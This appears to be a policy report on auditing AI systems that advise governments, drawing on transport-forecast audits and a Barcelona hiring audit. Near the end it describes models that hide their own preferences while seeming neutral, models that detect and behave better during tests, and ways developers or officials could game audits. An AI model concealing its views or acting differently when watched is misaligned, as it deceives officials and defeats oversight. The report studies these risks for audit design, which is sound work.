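|---|---|---|
| TalentClue, a recruitment platform | A ranked list of candidates who match a search | Analysts at the Barcelona agency, who choose a shortlist for the employer |
| The profiling algorithm of AMS, Austria's public employment service | A sorting of unemployed people into three groups, partly by gender and care obligations | The employment service |
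| STOPS | Ridership forecasts for new transit lines | Project sponsors and the Federal Transit Administration |

Rystrøm and colleagues found widely cited papers that apply the term "AI" to all five types, even hand-coded rules. STOPS is a travel model that the Federal Transit Administration calibrated on completed projects. Many people would not call it AI, but the term fits it at least as well as it fits hand-coded rules.

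American local governments can also buy AI tools that help them review permit applications, detect urban blight, evaluate proposals or analyse survey data. Some of these tools make recommendations, while others summarise evidence for officials to use.

The type of system matters most to an auditor who wants to find the cause of an error, though even hand-coded systems can have thousands of interacting rules, too many for a person to follow. To measure accuracy, an auditor needs only the stored output and the later result, whatever the type of system.

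### What vendors disclose

Private vendors supply most government AI, so a buyer's first evidence of accuracy is usually what the vendor chooses to disclose. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions for vendors. The GovAI Coalition, which American state and local governments founded in 2023, created the form to help public bodies decide what to buy.

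The researchers collected 39 forms that vendors had completed by October 2025. Two researchers scored the answers from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantive disclosure). The team also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies.

Vendors were best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 got the top score for this. Twenty-two got the lowest score on training data. The form also covers how vendors measure performance and what their current results are, but 21 gave no results. Of those, 18 mentioned a measure, such as accuracy, without giving a number.

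The numbers that vendors did give were hard to interpret. One reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", but a buyer can't judge that figure without knowing what the test contained. None of the vendors reported results on a public dataset, so outsiders could not repeat the tests. When asked about performance, one vendor cited a 70–90% reduction in report-writing time, which doesn't measure whether the reports are accurate.

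The interviews suggest why the answers are so thin. The coalition keeps a public, searchable registry of completed forms, and vendors must submit a form to join. Many therefore treat the form as advertising, and one vendor wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on it. Detailed results could expose a vendor to legal risk or help a competitor, and some buyers don't ask for them. One city employee cared only about how a product solved the problem, not how it worked. The coalition mainly checks whether forms are complete, not whether the answers are accurate.

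This is good evidence that the forms contain little about accuracy, but it doesn't show that the products are inaccurate. A vendor may have results it would share in private, and several interviewees valued the form mainly as the start of a conversation. Members of the research team volunteered in the coalition and discussed interim findings with it. This probably didn't distort the findings much, since they are unflattering to the form. Vendors outside the coalition may well disclose less.

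Even a complete form would usually describe tests the vendor ran before the sale. A city would still have to find out how often the product was wrong on the city's own permits or proposals.

### An audit of Barcelona's employment agency

Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, helps employers find staff. An employer submits a vacancy, and an analyst turns the requirements into filters and keywords. TalentClue then returns matching profiles, and the analyst chooses a shortlist from them. The employer interviews the candidates and decides whom to hire.

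Galdón-Clavell analysed about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy, from September 2017 to September 2022. The main measure was the disparate impact ratio:

$$\text{DIR} = \frac{\text{share of the disadvantaged group selected}}{\text{share of the reference group selected}}$$

American employment guidelines treat a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of adverse impact. Overall, women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The shortlists for particular kinds of jobs were less equal.

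| Kind of job | Women shortlisted (%) | Men shortlisted (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53 | 9.44 | 1.01 |
| Salary of €15,000–24,000 | 7.43 | 9.45 | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74 | 8.12 | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12 | 11.74 | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00 | 11.87 | 0.76 |

An audit that compared only the totals would have missed these differences. But this audit can't show that the agency passed over women who were as well qualified as the men, because it had no data on candidates' qualifications, skills or experience. It also can't separate the effects of TalentClue, the analysts and the pool of candidates.

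Some of the smaller results need checking. For example, the audit reports that analysts forwarded 0.077% of candidates from outside the EU to employers, but it gives the size of that group as 242, so forwarding even one person would be 0.4%.

The gap between the shares of men and women shortlisted also shrank over time, from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, while the overall share shortlisted fell from about 18% to 9%. A smaller overall share tends to produce a smaller gap, but this explains only part of the change. Assuming equal numbers of men and women, the ratio of the lower group's share to the higher group's rose from about 0.69 to 0.87. An auditor who looked only at 2017 would have reached a much harsher verdict than one who looked only at 2022.

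Galdón-Clavell therefore recommends continuous evaluation alongside periodic audits. Eticas, where Galdón-Clavell works, conducts audits and would presumably benefit from more of them, but the results support the recommendation.

#### What the audit could not see

Neither the auditors nor the agency had access to TalentClue's matching logic or to any tests of it. The agency also did not record which keywords and filters its analysts used, why they chose or rejected a candidate, or which profiles the platform had left out.

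The agency also did not systematically find out what happened after it sent a shortlist to an employer. The data include a status for hired candidates, but it may be incomplete, so the near-equality in hiring is less certain than the differences in shortlisting.

The audit's funding terms limited it to bias and fairness, so it did not assess whether TalentClue found suitable people. A ranking could treat men and women equally and still fail to do that. Assessing it would be the closest equivalent to checking whether a ridership forecast was right.

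Information from employers would help, but only with candidates on the shortlist. Nobody can observe how well the others would have done, just as nobody can observe how rejected railways would have performed. An agency could partly address this by occasionally shortlisting a few lower-ranked candidates and comparing how they did, though a transport ministry can't run the same experiment with rejected railways.

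### Registers and stored advice

A public register could in principle list each system's errors as well as its purpose. The GovAI Coalition's registry consists of completed FactSheets, so it describes purposes far better than performance. US federal agencies must also publish inventories of their AI uses. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) write in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that the Department of Homeland Security and its immigration enforcement agency, ICE, have not met even the minimal standards for these inventories. An inventory that falls short of those standards is unlikely to become a useful record of accuracy.

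Published results can also be selective. New York City requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. Galdón-Clavell cites a 2024 study of 391 employers in which 5% had posted an audit report, and 96% of the posted audits had ratios above 0.80. If employers with poor results were less likely to post them, the high pass rate is weak evidence about hiring tools in general.

Scoring AI advice also requires a stored record of it. New guidance from the US National Archives sets out when agencies should preserve AI-related material. The Archives accepts that no single approach suits every case, according to *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (Graham, 2026). The retention rules do not cover uses for "personal convenience", according to *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026).

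This exemption is reasonable for an official who asks a chatbot to tidy up an email. But suppose a planner asks one whether a tram or a bus line would attract more passengers, and then studies only the tram. The chatbot's answer may have influenced the decision more than the later formal forecast. If the planner considers the chat a personal convenience, there may be no record of it when the line opens.

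### Duties to monitor after deployment

The EU's AI Act includes a duty that sounds close to an ex-post evaluation. *Article 72*, which the European Commission publishes online in its amended form, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime to check that it still meets the Act's requirements, including an appropriate level of accuracy.

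For a predictive system, Article 72 could well require comparing predictions with results, but it does not specify this. It binds the provider, usually the company that developed the system, while often only the public body using the system knows the results. Under the article, users "may" supply data, and providers do not have to publish their findings.

Few planning forecasts would fall under the duty. The table shows how the Commission classifies some examples in *Critical Infrastructure* and *Essential Services*, two guidance pages on the Act.

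| What the AI system does | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Decides whether someone gets an essential public benefit | Yes |
| Monitors traffic and adjusts traffic lights | Yes |
| Analyses traffic data to suggest ways to improve the flow | No |
| Forecasts demand for electricity | No |
| Forecasts imbalances in the power grid, with a person supervising | No |

For infrastructure, the Commission asks whether a system has a direct safety function. It acknowledges that a wrong forecast of grid imbalances could mislead operators and affect the electricity supply, but it does not count the forecasting system as high-risk because the link to harm is indirect. A ridership forecast for a planned railway is even further from any safety function, so it would almost certainly be exempt, even though a wrong one can lead a government to waste billions.

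The duty also has little practical effect yet. An amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, postponed the requirements for high-risk uses such as hiring and benefits to December 2, 2027. According to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), they were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. Public authorities have until August 2, 2030, to bring older high-risk systems into line, and the Commission's guidance on monitoring plans is due by September 2, 2027.

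One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. According to *AI Act*, the European Parliament's summary of the timetable, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management.

#### American federal rules

In the United States, the main rules apply to the agencies that use AI. A 2025 memo from OMB, the White House budget office, requires them to follow minimum risk management practices for "high-impact" AI. JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* defines high-impact AI as AI that materially affects rights, services, safety or sensitive federal resources. Agencies must test such systems before use, monitor them afterwards and document their compliance within 365 days.

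Mondaq's *Watch what the federal government does, not what it says* reports that the practices address risks from AI that merely informs or influences a decision. A system is therefore not automatically exempt because an official has the final say. But agencies determine which uses are high-impact, and FAS, a science policy organisation, describes the approach as more flexible and agency-driven than the Biden administration's.

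Agencies may make surprising choices about which AI uses need stricter scrutiny. The US Office of Personnel Management said that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably doesn't need it, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). The EU treats AI in employment as high-risk, so a system like Barcelona's could face much stricter rules there than in the US federal government. An inspector general has also told the Small Business Administration to improve how it classifies high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

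Monitoring takes staff as well as rules. Will's *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (2026) quotes an IT official at the Agriculture Department who said that cuts had made it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop. One official's remark doesn't establish how common the problem is, but an agency that can't check advice when it arrives probably won't go back and check it years later.

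A second memo, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), covers contracts for large language models. Its principles concern truthfulness and ideological neutrality, not bias in the sense of average forecast error. Agencies must give users a way to report outputs that violate the principles. Vendors must supply documentation that includes benchmark scores for accuracy and bias, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*.

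Neither requirement would produce an accuracy record. A benchmark score comes from the vendor's tests, and users can report only the faults they notice. They are more likely to notice an answer they dislike than a forecast they like that proves wrong years later. The memo expires two years after it was issued unless OMB extends it, and most new transit lines take longer than that to open.

None of these AI rules specifically requires anyone to store a forecast and compare it with the outcome. An older transport rule does require this, through the before-and-after studies of transit lines. It applies based on the size of the grant, regardless of the forecasting method, so it would presumably cover a forecast from a language model.

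#### Audits of AI companies

Governments are also checking the safety measures of companies that develop AI. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) describes a White House process for doing this, though many of the details are confidential. These checks cover dangers such as misuse of a model, not the accuracy of its policy advice, so a company could have excellent safeguards against cyberattacks even if its model consistently overestimates ridership.

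*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically against standards set in advance. England's 15% standard for road forecasts is one such standard. An auditor of AI advice would first have to decide how accurate the advice must be.

### How the gaps compare with those in transport

In some ways, government use of AI resembles transit forecasting before sponsors had to report their results. Vendors fill in FactSheets to attract customers, much as early sponsors used forecasts to promote projects. Buyers have trouble judging the numbers, and records of how officials reached their decisions are often missing.

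Early transit forecasts were numbers, and operators counted their passengers anyway. The government could therefore compare forecast and actual ridership for ten lines in 1990, years before it required sponsors to make such comparisons. Much AI advice can't be checked this way. A summary of evidence can leave out an important study yet contain no prediction to check, and a ranking doesn't include a forecast of how well each candidate will do. Officials would have to decide in advance which later result would show that the advice was poor.

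Vendor secrecy need not prevent an agency from measuring a system's accuracy. Barcelona Activa would need TalentClue's matching logic to explain a bad ranking, but it could detect one using the rankings, the shortlists and information from employers. It could collect all of these either without the vendor's permission or by adding a condition to its contract.

AI advice on routine cases also provides far more data, far sooner. Researchers had to draw on more than four decades of projects to score 164 American transit forecasts, while Barcelona Activa handled hundreds of thousands of pairings in five years. Employers usually know within weeks or months whom they have hired. AI forecasts of new railways would take as long to check as earlier railway forecasts have.

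## How to audit an AI system that advises on public policy

A government could begin by auditing AI advice on routine cases, whose results are known within months, and then use the same procedure for decisions with slower results, such as building a railway. The transport record supports eight steps, some more strongly than others.

| Step | Transport finding that supports it | Strength of the evidence |
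|---|---|---|
| Store every forecast, with its inputs, before the decision | Missing information removed more than 1,000 projects from the largest road database | Strong |
| Store forecasts for rejected options | Building only the projects with the highest forecasts causes shortfalls even if the forecasts are honest | Proved in theory, but nobody knows the size of the effect in practice |
| Fix the scoring rule in advance | Phoenix's light rail scores anywhere from −18% to +58%, depending on the count and the forecast | Strong |
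| Compare forecasts with outcomes on a schedule | England evaluates all its major road schemes, so its record can't consist only of successes | Strong for a fair record, absent for better forecasts |
| Rerun misses with corrected inputs | Reruns explained most of the error on a Kentucky bypass but almost none on a Florida bridge | Moderate, from a handful of projects |
| Give a capable reviewer access to intermediate steps | Federal reviewers using Summit found faults that local modellers had missed | Good evidence that reviewers find faults, little on how much accuracy improves |
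| Publish the errors | Outsiders could see that US transit forecasts had improved less than the official average suggested | Strong for research, absent for better forecasts |
| Correct new forecasts from old errors | Corrections helped three of four groups of road projects but made the other much worse | Mixed |

The evidence is strongest for the steps that produce a reliable record. An agency that followed them would learn how wrong its AI adviser had been, but there is much less evidence from transport forecasting that the next forecast would be better.

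### What to store

The National Academies recommend three levels of record for road forecasts. A Bronze record contains the forecast, its date and method, and later the traffic count. Silver adds the assumptions and a plan for collecting data after the road opens. Gold adds the files needed to reproduce the forecast. Every project should have a Bronze record, while large or unusual projects and a sample of typical ones should have Silver or Gold.

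For an AI adviser, the record should contain the full request, any standing instructions that the agency or vendor added, the documents the system retrieved, the model version and settings, the answer and the time. Nearly all of this is text that a computer can save automatically, so an agency has little reason to keep less for minor cases.

A Gold record is harder to keep because it requires the model itself. Researchers could rerun travel models that were 15 years old because someone had kept the files. An agency that uses a language model on a company's servers has no such files. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) could not test a forecasting system that other researchers had described the same year, because the models it relied on were no longer available. An agency can avoid this problem by choosing a model with downloadable weights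 (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and keeping a copy.

The record should also include every attempt. Suppose an official asks the AI system for a ridership forecast five times and files the highest answer. If repeated answers vary around their average with a standard deviation of 15%, the highest of five will typically be about 17% above that average. Nobody has altered a number, and an auditor who saw only the filed forecast could not detect the selection.

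*Who Can Say No?* (2026), a proposal about companies that develop the most advanced AI, recommends recording each decision before anyone acts on it. The record would show who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision, who made it, whether anyone could still reverse it, and, later, what happened. The entry for challenges would be useful in government too, because it would show whether anyone had warned the official that a forecast looked doubtful.

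The National Academies' data format has a separate entry for each scenario, such as a road with two lanes, the same road with four lanes, or no road. A record of an AI system's forecasts could do the same. An auditor can't score most forecasts for rejected options, but they show how selective the decision was. From that and an estimate of the forecasts' random errors, the auditor can calculate the shortfall to expect from selection alone. If the calculation gives 13% and the chosen projects fall 13% short, the shortfall is no evidence that the system is biased.

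Records should begin before anyone filters the options. In the Barcelona employment data, Galdón-Clavell found no candidates aged 55 or over, although that age group made up 15.6% of the city's labour force. The audit found this gap by checking the data against official labour statistics. Comparing groups within the data could not have revealed it, because the missing group had no entries.

### Choosing the score before the outcome

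An agency that chooses a score after seeing the results can pick whichever one makes its system look best. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) uses an example to show that this is a risk even with standard measures such as the Brier score.

Suppose half the questions concern events with a 50% chance and half concern events with a 5% chance. One system predicts the rare events perfectly but always answers 50% on the others, so its Brier score is 0.125. Another always answers 5% on the rare events but does somewhat better on the others, scoring 0.15 there and about 0.10 overall. Lower scores are better, so the second system ranks higher, but a ministry worried about bridge failures would probably prefer the first.

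Calibration can mislead as well. If one of 100 cardinals will become pope, a forecaster who gives each a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. Another forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and about 0.5% to each of the others. The second forecaster is less well calibrated but more useful. Paleka and Goel's team therefore recommend reporting at least the Brier score, calibration and the logarithmic score, which heavily penalises confident mistakes.

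An overconfident system can also win a contest against a better forecaster by luck. Suppose the answers to 100 questions all depend on one election, which either party is equally likely to win. An honest forecaster answers 50% every time and scores 0.25. A gambler who assumes one party will win scores a perfect 0 if that party wins and the worst possible 1 if it loses. The gambler's average score of 0.5 is worse, but the gambler beats the honest forecaster half the time.

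An agency that tests 20 systems and buys the one with the best score may be buying one that made risky forecasts and got lucky. It is unclear whether current AI forecasters take such risks, but the winner of a human forecasting contest in 2022 admitted to something similar. Testing over several separate periods makes it harder to win by luck.

The agency should also set the dates for comparing forecasts with outcomes. The schedule should cover long-range forecasts as well as early ones, because a sponsor can nudge the forecasts that accuracy reports leave out, as the US government suspected in Orlando. The National Academies are therefore too optimistic in arguing that regular reports remove any incentive to "nudge" a forecast.

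### Reruns and reviewers

Auditors should rerun the inaccurate forecasts and also a random sample of the accurate ones. Boston's forecast for its rebuilt motorway was close partly because errors offset each other. Examining only the inaccurate forecasts would leave such errors uncorrected.

When auditors rerun an old AI forecast, the model's training data may already include the outcome. Paleka and Goel's team tested a version of GPT-4o that reported no knowledge of events after October 2023. When they told it that its knowledge extended to November 2023, it gave November 15 as the date of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi. The answer may have been a guess, because news reports had already discussed the visit in October.

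Limiting a web search to old pages doesn't fully solve the problem. The same researchers searched for "wuhan" among pages dated before December 2018, a year before the pandemic, and the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology. The search engine apparently ranked the old pages using later interest in the institute.

Auditors also cannot easily tell from a score whether a model has remembered the answer. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026), a study of models that read central banks' statements, found that even models that could not know the outcome did not score the 50% expected from guessing. Auditors should therefore use the original model where they can, and should not assume that a newer model forecasts better just because it does better on an old case.

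A reviewer also needs to see how the system reached its number. In the AuditForecast procedure, the AI agent must check that no factor is already part of the base probability and that no two factors have the same underlying cause. When Cao and colleagues removed either check in their 37-event test, the forecasts became slightly less accurate. The difference could be chance, but the checks are meant to prevent double counting, a fault that a travel modeller would recognise. For example, a forecast might count a new housing estate once in the population figures and again as a special reason to expect more passengers.

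The reviewer should come from outside the agency. Verma and colleagues note that outsiders rarely see the results of internal audits and tend not to find them credible. The Federal Transit Administration had a similar problem when it evaluated the effects of its own reviews.

### The same case in three roles

An auditor can submit the same case file to an AI system as the project's sponsor, an opponent and a neutral official, many times in each role, and compare the answers. Each conversation starts afresh, so the system has no memory of the other roles. This test would be nearly impossible with human forecasters, because a forecaster would remember the first answer. The auditor could present each role to a different consultant, but then couldn't separate the effect of the role from the differences between consultants.

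The forecast from run $j$ in role $r$ is

$$F_{rj} = T + b + s_r + e_{rj}$$

where $T$ is the true outcome, $b$ the error that all runs on this case have in common, $s_r$ the shift that the role causes, and $e_{rj}$ random variation. When the auditor subtracts the average forecast for the opponent from the average for the sponsor, $T$ and $b$ drop out. The remainder is the difference between the two shifts, plus some noise. The auditor can therefore measure it before the line opens, or even if nobody ever builds it.

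Suppose the system forecasts an average of 11,000 daily passengers for a tram's sponsor, 10,000 for a neutral official and 9,500 for an opponent. The runs vary with a standard deviation of 1,500, and there are 36 in each role. The gap between sponsor and opponent is 1,500, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 800 to 2,200, so chance is a poor explanation. The number of runs needed in each role to detect a gap of $\delta$ with 80% probability is

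$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the runs. Here, detecting a gap of 1,000 passengers takes 36 runs per role, and detecting a gap of 500 takes 142.

The National Academies call this a test of reliability. A forecast is reliable if another analyst with reasonable assumptions would get nearly the same result, which can be checked before the project opens. But a reliable forecast can still be wrong. A system that forecast a ridership of 10,000 in all three roles would pass the test even if the true ridership turned out to be 5,000.

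#### The closest published experiment

In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) used a similar design. They asked six models 220 contested questions, 50 of them on public policy. They first made each model choose a side six times per question to establish which side it favoured. Then, in new conversations, a user who leaned towards one side or the other asked the model for help.

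Two AI judges scored the replies from −4 to +4, with positive scores for the side the model favoured. If $a$ is the average score when the user leans towards that side and $b$ the average when the user leans against it, then

$$\text{model's own influence} = \frac{a+b}{2}, \qquad \text{user's influence} = \frac{a-b}{2}$$

If a model scores +3 and −1, its own influence is 1 and the user's influence is 2. A model that always agrees with the user scores +4 and −4, so its own influence is 0 and the user's is 4. For a model that always argues for its own side, these values are 4 and 0.

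On public policy, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.8-27B and Ministral 14B mostly followed the user, while Grok 4.6 tended to push its own view. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B reached no verdict in about 88% of their replies. An official could therefore get quite different advice on the same question from systems that seem interchangeable.

These results show a weakness in comparing only the system's answers to a sponsor and an opponent. A gap between those answers indicates that the system follows its user, but a system that pushes its own view on everyone may show no gap. On contested choices, the auditor can look for this by making the system pick a side first. On numerical forecasts, the auditor can detect a system that is equally wrong in every role only by comparing its forecasts with the outcome.

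The wording of the request also affects the results. When users asked for an argument for one side, all six models argued at nearly full strength, whichever side it was. A common test of political even-handedness uses this kind of request, so it would miss most of the differences. Auditors should instead copy the requests that officials make.

The experiment is limited as evidence about policy advice because it used only one English template for each kind of request, nobody checked the AI judges against human judges, and the questions had no correct answers. It shows that the method can distinguish between systems, but not how much a ridership forecast would change.

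#### Neutral versions and opposite versions

Researchers disagree about whether to test opposite roles. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes an automated audit that removes a user's stated opinions from a conversation, gives the neutral version to a fresh copy of the model and compares the two replies. Its instructions forbid reversing an opinion. This method makes it easier to keep the task the same and needs only one extra version. But comparing a sponsor's request with a neutral one can't show how the system would have treated an opponent. Auditors can make both comparisons by testing the sponsor, opponent and neutral roles.

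Real sponsors also choose what goes into the case file. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of AI legal advice, found that models can accept a client's account of a dispute without checking it and build legal arguments on it. The advice may look good to anyone who has seen only the client's side. An auditor who gives all three roles the same file will miss this, so some tests should use files prepared by a real sponsor and a real opponent.

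If a system does respond to roles, the agency can try hiding them. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) tests this on disputes between a user and someone else. In one version, the model is told to ignore which side is the user's, and in another, that information is removed. A transport ministry could remove roles from its requests by having a clerk rewrite them before they reach the system.

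#### Checking forecasts against each other

Auditors can also find faults before the outcome is known by checking whether a system's answers are consistent. Suppose a system gives a tram line an 80% chance of opening by 2032, and a 50% chance of carrying more than 10,000 passengers a day if it does. Those two answers imply a 40% chance of both. If the system gives 55% when asked for that chance directly, at least one of its three answers is wrong.

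Paleka and Sudhir's team ran ten kinds of consistency check on models from 2024. More consistent systems generally had better Brier scores, and for some checks the correlation was above 0.9. But when the researchers adjusted a system's answers to make them more consistent, its forecasts did not become more accurate. An agency can use the checks to find faults, but it shouldn't reward vendors for passing them.

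### How many forecasts an audit needs

Even with good records, an auditor may have too few forecasts to detect a bias. Suppose the errors of individual forecasts have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, and the auditor wants to detect an average error of 10 points. The usual standard allows a 5% risk of a false alarm and requires an 80% chance of detecting a bias that is really there. The number of independent forecasts needed is

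$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 30^2}{10^2} \approx 71$$

A busy agency could collect 71 forecasts within weeks. But if they all come from one model, their errors are unlikely to be independent. For example, if the model wrongly assumes that people will soon stop working from home, its ridership forecasts will probably be too high in every city.

If the errors of any two forecasts have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ forecasts carry as much information about the average as

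$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 200 forecasts and a correlation of 0.1, this is $200/20.9$, or about 10. The table shows how quickly a small correlation reduces the value of 200 forecasts.

| Correlation between errors | Equivalent independent forecasts | Smallest bias the audit can reliably detect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 6 |
| 0.01 | 67 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 18 | 20 |
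| 0.1 | 10 | 27 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 46 |

Collecting more forecasts of the same kind hardly helps, because their errors share a common part that averaging doesn't reduce. At a correlation of 0.1, even 1,000 forecasts provide only as much information as 9.9 independent ones, and no number of them can provide more than 10 independent ones would. With these figures, the common part of the error has a standard deviation of about 9.5 points, and the part specific to each forecast has one of about 28.5. Averaging 200 forecasts shrinks the specific part to 2 points but leaves the common part at 9.5, nearly as large as the bias the auditor is looking for.

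High unemployment during the Great Recession reduced traffic on many roads at once, and Hoque's adjustment for unemployment moved the average forecast error of 879 road projects by 10 points. That average is less precise than the sample size implies, because the projects mostly reflect the effects of one recession.

Three bad years in a row might reflect a single wrong assumption that the forecasts shared. An auditor can reduce this problem by sampling forecasts from different years and subjects, and by rerunning forecasts with the actual value of a shared assumption. In the road example, that would mean replacing the assumed unemployment rate with the actual one before judging the forecasters.

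#### A second AI as a check

A second AI system may add less independent information than it seems to. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared the errors of three older models on 568 yes-or-no questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula above, three such models provide about as much information as 1.2 independent ones.

This probably overstates how much the models' faults overlap. If two excellent forecasters both give an event a 10% chance and it happens, both have an error of 90 points, although neither made a mistake. A better test uses questions with fixed answers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined 15 small models' rough estimates of known quantities and found correlations of about 0.6 to 0.7 between the models' errors when it limited the influence of extreme cases.

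When one model answered the same question repeatedly in that study, its answers varied almost independently around its typical error. Running a model more times therefore makes the answer steadier but no less biased. Better models may not solve the problem either, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer.

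None of these studies measured how one model's errors correlate across policy questions, so the correlation of 0.1 in the example is only an illustration. An agency would have to estimate the correlation from its own records, which is another reason to keep them.

### Where the comparison with transport fails

#### Advice without a number

When an official asks an AI system whether a city should have bus lanes, the answer may not include a forecast that can be scored. The agency can ask the system to add one, such as how much faster buses will run after a year. Scoring that forecast would test only part of the advice, because a system could predict bus speeds well and still leave out the effect on shopkeepers.

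Some researchers doubt that accuracy should be the main concern. *From Prediction to Foresight* (2025) argues that policymaking needs not only accurate predictions from past data but also an understanding of interconnected social and environmental systems and a commitment to ethical decisions. This is a fair objection to an audit that scores only forecasts, but forecasts still need to be scored, because an official weighing the ethics of a railway needs to know roughly how many people will use it.

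#### Advice that changes the outcome

Suppose a system forecasts 5,000 passengers a day for a new line, so the operator runs a train every 20 minutes instead of every 10. If the line then attracts 5,000 passengers, the forecast looks perfect, even though more frequent trains might have attracted 8,000. A forecast can also look wrong because someone acted on it. For example, an operator may respond to a forecast of severe overcrowding by buying more trains, which then prevent the overcrowding.

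Transport has the same difficulty, as the infrequent trains to San Francisco's airport showed. AI could make it worse if many agencies use the same system, because they might all react to its forecasts in the same way. An auditor can ask for a separate forecast for each level of service before the decision, then score the one that matches what the operator did, but the others can't be checked.

#### Models that disappear

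Few AI models stay in use for as long as a transit line takes to plan and build. By the time a line opens, the agency will probably have replaced the model that made the forecast, and auditors may learn little about the new model from the old one's errors.

The National Academies suggest testing a new travel model on completed projects to see whether it reproduces the change in traffic that followed. This works less well for a language model, which may have read about the results. It is better to give the new language model stored requests about projects that have not yet opened. If its answers are close to the old model's, the old model's accuracy record is probably still some guide. If they differ widely, the agency should use a wide range for its forecasts until it has new results.

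Even when a model is still available, an agency may not know exactly how it ran. Pradhan and colleagues could not verify that Grok 4.6 had used the randomness setting they sent, because one part of the service accepted the setting and another rejected it. An official with an ordinary subscription would probably know even less.

#### Reasons that don't explain the answer

A reviewer can examine the steps a travel model used to calculate its forecast, but a language model's written reasons may not be the process that produced its advice. Pradhan and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the internal activity of Ministral, a language model that almost always followed the user's view on public policy. The probe was 88% accurate at identifying the side the model itself favoured, compared with a baseline of 53%, even though the model's replies gave almost no sign of that preference.

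In other cases the hidden preference did affect the advice. Artificially pushing Qwen's internal activity away from the side it preferred changed its average score from +1.29 to −1.76, so it argued for the opposite side. Across all six models, 85% of replies that criticised the user's position did not disclose that the model had a view. An official reading such a reply would probably take it for a neutral assessment.

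*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that this calls for a new kind of official record. Courts review the reasons an agency gives for a decision, but an AI's reasons, if it has any, lie in patterns of internal activity that people can't yet interpret. The article proposes new legal rules and investment in technical auditing.

Until such methods exist, an auditor can test stated reasons by changing the facts behind them. If a system attributes a high ridership forecast to a planned university campus, the auditor can remove the campus from the case file and run the system again. If the forecast stays the same, the campus was probably not the reason. This test can expose a false explanation without revealing what actually produced the forecast.

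### Cost, confidentiality and gaming

Storage costs little, since the National Academies' database of more than 2,000 projects and 16,000 road segments took up less than 50 megabytes. Testing a case in three roles with 36 runs each takes 108 requests, and an agency could reserve this test for major decisions and a sample of ordinary ones. The largest expense is likely to be staff time, especially to collect outcomes and investigate errors. The full procedure would probably not be worthwhile for a small agency with a few low-stakes uses, but it would still be worth saving the requests and answers.

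Confidentiality is a stronger objection, since a request may contain personal data or a bidder's prices. *Who Can Say No?* proposes that a supervisor read the whole record, while the public sees a summary that protects the names of people who raised objections. A government could keep the record's contents secret, but not its existence. The National Academies similarly offer road agencies a choice of local, private or public storage, although they prefer public storage because more people can then analyse the data.

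Vendors may also want to protect their methods, but an auditor can run the role test with the same access as an ordinary user.

The hardest objection to answer is that developers could game the audit by training a system to give consistent answers in the three standard roles while it still responds to subtler hints about what the client wants. Recent models can also often detect when they are being tested, and may behave better during tests. Auditors can make gaming harder by keeping some cases secret, varying the wording and testing with altered copies of real requests, but they probably can't prevent it.

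Officials can also game the audit. A planner who wants a tram could try different wordings on a private account, then officially submit only the one that produced a favorable forecast. The official record would contain a single, properly stored request. An auditor could reword that request and run it many times. A filed forecast much higher than the new ones would deserve a closer look, although it could also be high by chance.
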